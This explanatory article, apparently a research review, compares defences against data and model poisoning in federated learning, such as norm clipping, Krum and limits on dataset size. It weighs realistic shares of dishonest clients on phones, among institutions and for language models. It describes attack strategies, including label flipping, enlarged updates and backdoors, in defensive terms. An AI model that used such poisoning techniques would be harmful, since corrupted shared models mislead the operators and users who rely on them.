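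Norm clipping also requires much less computation than Multi-Krum. In a round of 5,000 clients, Multi-Krum makes about 12.5 million comparisons because it compares every pair of updates, while norm clipping only measures the length of each update.

With few dishonest clients, a badly chosen defence can lower accuracy more than the attack does. The 2021 study also compared the rules on CIFAR-10 without an attack. Plain averaging, norm clipping and the trimmed mean all reached 86.6% accuracy, Multi-Krum 86.2% and the median 84.2%, but Krum only 46.9%. Han and colleagues argued in 2023 that attacks are rare in practice, yet nearly all existing defences lower accuracy even when there is no attack. They suggested switching a defence on only after detecting an attack. That makes sense for a rule like Krum, but there is little reason to do it with norm clipping if clipping doesn't reduce accuracy.

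Shejwalkar and colleagues recommend limiting the size of each client's dataset to defend against flipped labels, and FEMNIST illustrates why this should help. If 0.1% of clients are dishonest, that is 34 clients. With 20,000 examples each, they would have 680,000 false examples against FEMNIST's 671,585 real images, so about half of all the training data would be false. The researchers consider 100 times the honest average to be the largest realistic dataset, because phones can process only so much data in a round. At that size, the 34 clients would have 68,000 false examples, or about 9% of the total.

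They report that datasets within this limit did negligible damage even when 10% of clients were dishonest. In their later summary, they are more cautious and write that the effect under plain averaging depends on the dataset.

The server can't see how much data a client has, so the training software on the phone would have to enforce the limit by stopping after a fixed number of examples. This would work against an attacker who can change only the data, but one who also controls the software could ignore the limit, so the server would still need norm clipping.

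### Training among a few institutions

None of this carries over easily to training among banks or hospitals. These federations usually have at most 100 members, all active in every round, so one dishonest member is at least 1% of the total. In Muallem and colleagues' federation of three, it was 33%. The share of dishonest clients in most published experiments would be ordinary in federations this small, provided that an institution would behave dishonestly at all.

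Shejwalkar and colleagues think false updates are unlikely here because the members have contracts with one another and professionals maintain their software. An attack would require a strong incentive, probably financial, for several members to break their contracts or for one to hack the others. Mouri and colleagues also consider a coordinated attack unrealistic because the attacker would have to breach several secure networks. But in a federation of five, an attacker who breached one network would control a fifth of the clients.

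In 2021, Shejwalkar and colleagues also tested data poisoning among 50 institutions and found no effect on accuracy, even under plain averaging. But they assumed that the false data came from a small percentage of the institutions' customers, either spread evenly or concentrated in a few institutions, so they did not test an institution whose whole dataset is wrong. Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues' 2021 experiment came closer to that case, and mostly wrong labels at one organisation in five were enough to ruin the shared model. Labels could be this wrong without any dishonesty, for example if a hospital exported its diagnosis codes incorrectly.

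### Newer estimates

Chen and colleagues agree that earlier studies used too many dishonest clients, but they consider 1% to 10% realistic, which is 10 to 1,000 times the limits from 2021. They took this range from earlier research on backdoors, so it is no better supported by data on real attacks than those limits. In their simulation, the server selects ten of 100 clients per round. One dishonest client is already 1% of the total, so they could not have tested a lower share.

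This study tested attacks on images, text and tables, using plain averaging and clients with unequal data, computing power and network connections. It measured the average loss of accuracy over the last 10% of rounds to avoid depending on a single round, which would capture the collapse that the 2021 study missed. It concludes that the usual tests often overstate the danger, and that under more realistic conditions attacks are less stable and depend more on the dataset.

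In phone-based training, for example, the server doesn't wait for clients that take too long. An attacker that needs to see the honest updates before computing a false one has to wait for the slowest honest client, and Chen and colleagues point out that it may then miss the deadline. Fang and colleagues' attack was by far the slowest in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, so it would probably have the same problem.

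Chen and colleagues also rule out enlarged updates, because the loss of accuracy would expose the attacker. This is a good reason for someone planting a backdoor to avoid them, but it is less convincing for an untargeted attack, which aims to lower accuracy. Because enlarged updates made a single client so destructive under plain averaging, leaving them out could make plain averaging look safer than it is.

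Many operators may rely on plain averaging. Chen and colleagues found protection against poisoning in only three of the 14 federated-learning platforms they listed. The true number is at least four, because they counted FedML as unprotected, although Han and colleagues built an add-on for it, FedSecurity, that includes Krum and norm clipping.

Some recent work tests very small shares of dishonest clients, but with backdoor attacks. *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (2025) compares 0.1% and 1% dishonest clients among 5,600, or about 6 and 56 clients, and finds only modest differences between them. Backdoors barely lower overall accuracy, so this result is of little use for judging the attacks compared here, though it suggests that having fewer dishonest clients doesn't always make an attack much weaker.

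There is even less evidence for language models. Han and colleagues expected in 2023 that organisations would train such models together on data they cannot pool, and that people's devices would fine-tune local copies on their own data. They thought that both attacks and defences might work less well on such large models, but noted a significant gap in knowledge. The realistic share of dishonest clients probably depends more on who trains the model than on the type of model. If a dozen companies fine-tune a model together, one dishonest company is about 8% of the federation, and the limits proposed for phones do not apply.
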